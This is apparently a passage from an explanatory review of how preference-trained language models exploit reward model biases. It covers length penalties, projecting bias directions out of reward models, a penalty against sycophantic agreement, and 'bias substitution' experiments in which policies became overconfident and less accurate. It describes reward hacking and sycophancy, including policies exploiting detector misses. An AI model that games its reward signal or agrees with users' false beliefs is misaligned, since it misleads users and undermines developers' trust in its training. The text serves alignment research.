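Agreement between a rater and a helper is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs and are wrong on about 6% of those. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every pair and are wrong on 20% of them.

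Expert feedback can help when a rater perceives an answer's qualities correctly but weights them wrongly. Min and colleagues simulated an expert who labeled 432 pairs of answers and a less skilled rater who labeled 8,218. Both used the same human ratings of each answer's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted those ratings differently. The researchers used influence functions to find which of the rater's labels conflicted with the expert's, then adjusted the rater's weights. The rater's agreement with the expert rose by 15.8%, and the resulting reward model's accuracy rose by 2.2%.

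The rater in this simulation always knew how correct an answer was and only gave correctness the wrong weight. The simulation leaves out the harder problem of a real rater who mistakes a false answer for a true one. Such a rater could have exactly the same priorities as the expert and still choose the false answer.

Developers can reduce that problem by asking for answers that are easier to check, such as a claim with a quotation from its source or a program with a set of tests. But raters still have to check them, and Li and Aral's experiment with broken links suggests that many don't. The check also has to cover the part of the answer that is wrong, and in Wen and colleagues' study the evaluators' own tests often didn't.

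## What happens when one bias is removed

A developer who knows that a reward model overvalues some feature can correct the score instead of relabeling the data. Several such corrections exist for length, hedging and agreement, and each targets a single feature. But the features of an answer tend to vary together, so changing the reward for one can also change how often the policy produces others.

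### Subtracting a length penalty

The simplest correction charges for each token:

corrected reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

With λ = 4, adding 100 tokens is worthwhile only if it raises the reward model's score by at least four points. Direct preference optimization has no separate score to correct, so R-DPO (Park et al., 2024) adds an equivalent penalty to the training objective.

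Developers can choose λ by hand or estimate it. To estimate it, they take a set of test answers, fit the scores with a weighted sum of features, and subtract the part due to length:

score ≈ g₁ · length + g₂ · confidence + g₃ · agreement + …

corrected score = score − g₁ · length

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that checking this correction on the same answers can't show how it affects a trained policy. Repeating the fit on those answers always gives a length weight of exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. The fit could give a different length weight on the trained policy's own answers.

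### Projecting a direction out of the reward model

Fein and colleagues instead remove the direction that represents a bias inside the reward model. For length, they took this direction from padded and unpadded versions of the same correct solutions. If h is the internal representation of an answer and p is the direction, scaled to length one, the corrected representation is:

h_new = h − α · (p · h) · p

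The product p · h measures how far the answer lies along the direction. Setting α = 1, as they did in nearly all their experiments, removes that component entirely. To remove several biases at once, they first made the directions perpendicular to one another.

If the final layer computes the score as a weighted sum w · h, the projection changes the score by −α · (w · p) · (p · h). This has the same form as a length penalty, with the reward model's internal measure of length replacing the token count. For example, if α is 1, w · p is 0.2, and a padded answer lies six units further along p than a short one, the projection lowers the padded answer's score by 1.2 points relative to the short one's. If w · p is negative, the projection raises the padded answer's relative score instead. This helps with newer reward models that penalize padded but correct solutions, because a penalty on token count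 would make their error worse.

On the math problems, the projection narrowed the accuracy gap between padded and unpadded solutions without lowering accuracy on the unpadded ones. Removing the hedging direction made the reward models more accurate when the correct answer was hedged. Their preference for flat wording also came to depend on whether they had ranked the options correctly, with the flat version scoring higher when they had and the hedged version scoring higher when they had not. Fein and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2, which they had not used to find the directions. All these tests score existing answers, so they don't show what a policy trained on the corrected reward would write.

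### The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising

Shapira and colleagues start from a requirement on the policy. On prompts where the user holds a false belief, the trained policy must not agree more often than the base policy does. Among all policies that meet this requirement, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. They prove that exactly one such policy exists, and that training reaches it if every agreeing answer on these prompts loses:

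λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀))

As before, m₁/m₀ is the factor by which optimization multiplies the odds of agreement. The penalty multiplies them by e^(−βλ), which cancels the increase exactly. In the antibiotics example with a 60/40 preference and β = 5, the odds would grow by a factor of 7.6, so the penalty λ is ln(7.6)/5, or 0.405 points, which is the whole lead the raters gave to agreement. Agreement stays at 30%, no better than before training. But the penalty doesn't change the relative odds of two agreeing answers or of two corrections, so the policy still improves in other respects.

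The right penalty depends on how hard developers optimize. In the earlier example, where every agreeing answer scores 1 and one correction in a hundred scores 5, the right penalty is 0.79 points at β = 0.5. At β = 2 it is zero, because the rare high-scoring corrections already drive agreement down.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt takes a lot of compute and may not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement from rising. Agreement can still rise on some prompts under this penalty. In the earlier example, the reward favors agreement on 35% of prompts and correction on the rest. A penalty of about 0.33 points would hold the overall rate at 14%, but agreement would still rise from 30% to 39% on the prompts where the reward favors it.

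The proof shows that the correction is optimal in theory, but Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with it. They leave open how much of the benefit of preference training it would preserve. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward, but did not use this formula to set the size of the penalty.

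Anyone who applies the penalty needs to know which prompts contain false beliefs and needs a reliable detector of agreement. The detector could be a language model acting as a judge, a small trained classifier or a direction in a model's activations. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is often implicit, that any practical detector will make mistakes, and that optimization may exploit those mistakes.

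Suppose the detector misses one in five agreeing answers because they only imply that antibiotics will help. The base policy agrees in 30% of its answers, but the detector counts only 24%. A penalty computed from the detector's counts would be about 0.32 points, and after training the detector would still count 24% of answers as agreeing. The agreeing answers it misses would have grown from 6% to 30% of the total, so the policy would agree 54% of the time.

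### How a correction changes other features

Lamparth and colleagues call the general problem *bias substitution*: a correction suppresses one feature, and optimization moves onto others correlated with it. In their simplest model, the features follow bell curves and the reward is a weighted sum of them. If a correction removes a points of reward per unit of length, the average of any other feature changes by:

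−β · a · Cov₀(length, other feature)

Cov₀ is the covariance among the base policy's responses. Suppose longer answers hedge more, so that length and confidence, both measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of −0.4. With β = 1, removing half a point of reward per unit of length raises confidence by 0.2 standard deviations. This happens even if the reward model gives confidence no weight, because the reward for length had been lowering confidence. True quality follows the same rule, so it falls if longer answers were in fact better.

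To test this in a language model, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the Skywork reward model built on Llama 8B. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. They trained for 600 steps at a tilt strength of β = 50, using four random seeds for each length penalty (0, 4 and 8).

They then asked the models 1,000 trivia questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be correct. The figures for trained models are averages over the four seeds.

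| Measurement | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions, free-form answers | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence for telling right answers from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
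| Correct answers abandoned after the user objected | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Answers became shorter, as intended. With the larger penalty, the models also became more confident and much less accurate, and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Without a penalty, preference training left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so it did not cause these problems on its own. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed them.

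A length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes extra words, and Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model favors unhedged answers even without the penalty. Optimization is therefore likely to push the policy toward confident answers. But Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the reward model favored confidence among the trained policy's own answers, or measure whether refusals increased.

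The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, 15 from lower accuracy and four from higher confidence. The researchers would have called the result an overcorrection if confidence had not risen, so the label "substitution" depends on that four-point rise. Accuracy clearly fell at λ = 8, but the size of the drop is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the 41% runs from 29% to 52%. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy could be due to chance. The experiment also covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

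Sycophancy did not change significantly, although a length penalty could favor agreement. Lamparth and colleagues separately analyzed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. The starting model already gave up 65% of its correct answers under pressure, which may have left little room for an increase in sycophancy.

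The same reward model has other biases that can be exploited. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy rewrote answers without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with a language model's judgments. Of the 17 features they tested, the reward model rewarded 10 that the language model judged undesirable, including invented supporting details and triple spaces between words.

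### Why a fixed test set cannot confirm a correction

Lamparth and colleagues sort corrections by what happens to the optimized policy:

| True reward | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Improvement with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

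It can be proved that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from an improvement with a side effect, a harmful substitution or an overcorrection. This holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every test answer.

The proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and test set. The reward is the sum of length, a second unwanted feature and true quality, and the correction removes length. In the test set, the three are uncorrelated. Only the base policy differs between the cases:

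| Correlation of length with the second feature | Correlation of length with true quality | Result of removing the reward for length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | Slightly positive | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | Overcorrection |

Any benchmark would give the same score in all four cases, because everything it could measure is the same. The results still differ because removing the reward for length also removes whatever accompanied length in each base policy's answers.

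The word "substitution" is slightly misleading here because the definition includes any change in another unwanted feature, and in this construction the second feature becomes less common. If its correlation with length had the opposite sign, it would become more common, and the proof would still work.

Accuracy scores also miss changes in the scale of the rewards, because they depend only on which answer ranks higher. If a correction halves every reward, accuracy stays the same, but the policy changes as if β had been halved. In the antibiotics example, agreement would rise to 54% instead of 76%, and a developer might conclude that the correction had removed a bias when it had only weakened the optimization.

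According to a companion theorem, developers can determine the category by training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then comparing the true quality and the other unwanted features of the two policies' own responses. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those quantities define the categories, but it is still useful for knowing what to measure.

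The result means that developers can't use accurate judgments of ordinary answers to establish that a particular correction will help, even when those judgments show that raters overvalue length or agreement, and by how much. The correction's effect depends on what else changes in the policy's answers. Developers therefore have to judge it on the answers the policy gives after training with the correction, even if all of those answers look typical.

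The theorem applies only when the test set differs from the base policy's own output, as Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge. If the test answers are samples from the base policy and the tilt strength is known, developers can weight each sample by e^(β·r) and estimate the optimized policy's averages without training it. This estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy settles on responses that the base policy rarely gives, but it should work much better for exploits made of common responses. In the 60/40 antibiotics example, no response becomes more than about 2.6 times as likely, so a moderate number of samples would be enough. The estimate still assumes that training comes close to the ideal policy, and someone has to know which answers are right.

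### Corrections that passed their own tests

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published length corrections on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had studied. One was Fein and colleagues' projection. The other, from Huang and colleagues' *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), fits a smooth curve to reward against length over many answers and subtracts that curve from the rewards.

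The calibration worked by its own measure: the average size of the correlation between length and reward, pooled across all prompts, fell from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. But best-of-N chooses among answers to a single prompt, so the table gives the correlation among answers to the same prompt. It also shows how often the answers chosen with each correction beat those chosen without it, in comparisons adjusted for length.

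| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, projection | Correlation, calibration | Win rate, projection | Win rate, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
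| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

After calibration, all four newer models favored shorter answers to the same prompt, and in three of them this preference was stronger than any length preference they had before. To see how this can happen, suppose that essay prompts get 500-word answers that score about 5, factual prompts get 100-word answers that score about 1, and length makes no difference among answers to the same prompt. A curve fitted to all the answers attributes about one point to every 100 words. Subtracting that curve from the scores removes the overall correlation between length and score, but a longer answer to any given prompt now loses about a point for every 100 extra words.

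On grade-school math problems, all five models favored longer solutions to the same problem after calibration. Calibration lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy in choosing a correct solution from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the projection left it almost unchanged at 71.3%.

The projection reduced the correlation within prompts for every model on AlpacaEval and improved the chosen answers for four of the five. With the AllenAI model, the chosen answers got worse even though the correlation moved closer to zero. Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers, so this failure is evidence against their own method. The re-test did not measure confidence or sycophancy in the chosen answers, so it doesn't show whether the failures were substitutions or overcorrections.

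Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. In five of them, including the two re-tested methods, true reward fell in at least one setting. Another twelve measured the optimized policy and found an improvement, but did not report what happened to a stated set of other features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the policy's true quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the optimized policy's answers, although length corrections are likely to affect it. No work therefore reported enough to establish that a bias was gone rather than replaced by another, but the survey doesn't show that most corrections fail.

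They advise developers to use the corrected reward in best-of-N or a short training run, starting from at least two base policies of different origins. Developers should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, as well as the spread of scores before and after the correction. If quality falls, they should try weaker versions of the correction. If a weaker version improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried real information about quality.

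A correction that passes all these checks might still have moved the bias to a feature nobody measured, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend claiming only that no substitution occurred among the measured features. They also advise judging quality by a standard independent of the reward being optimized.
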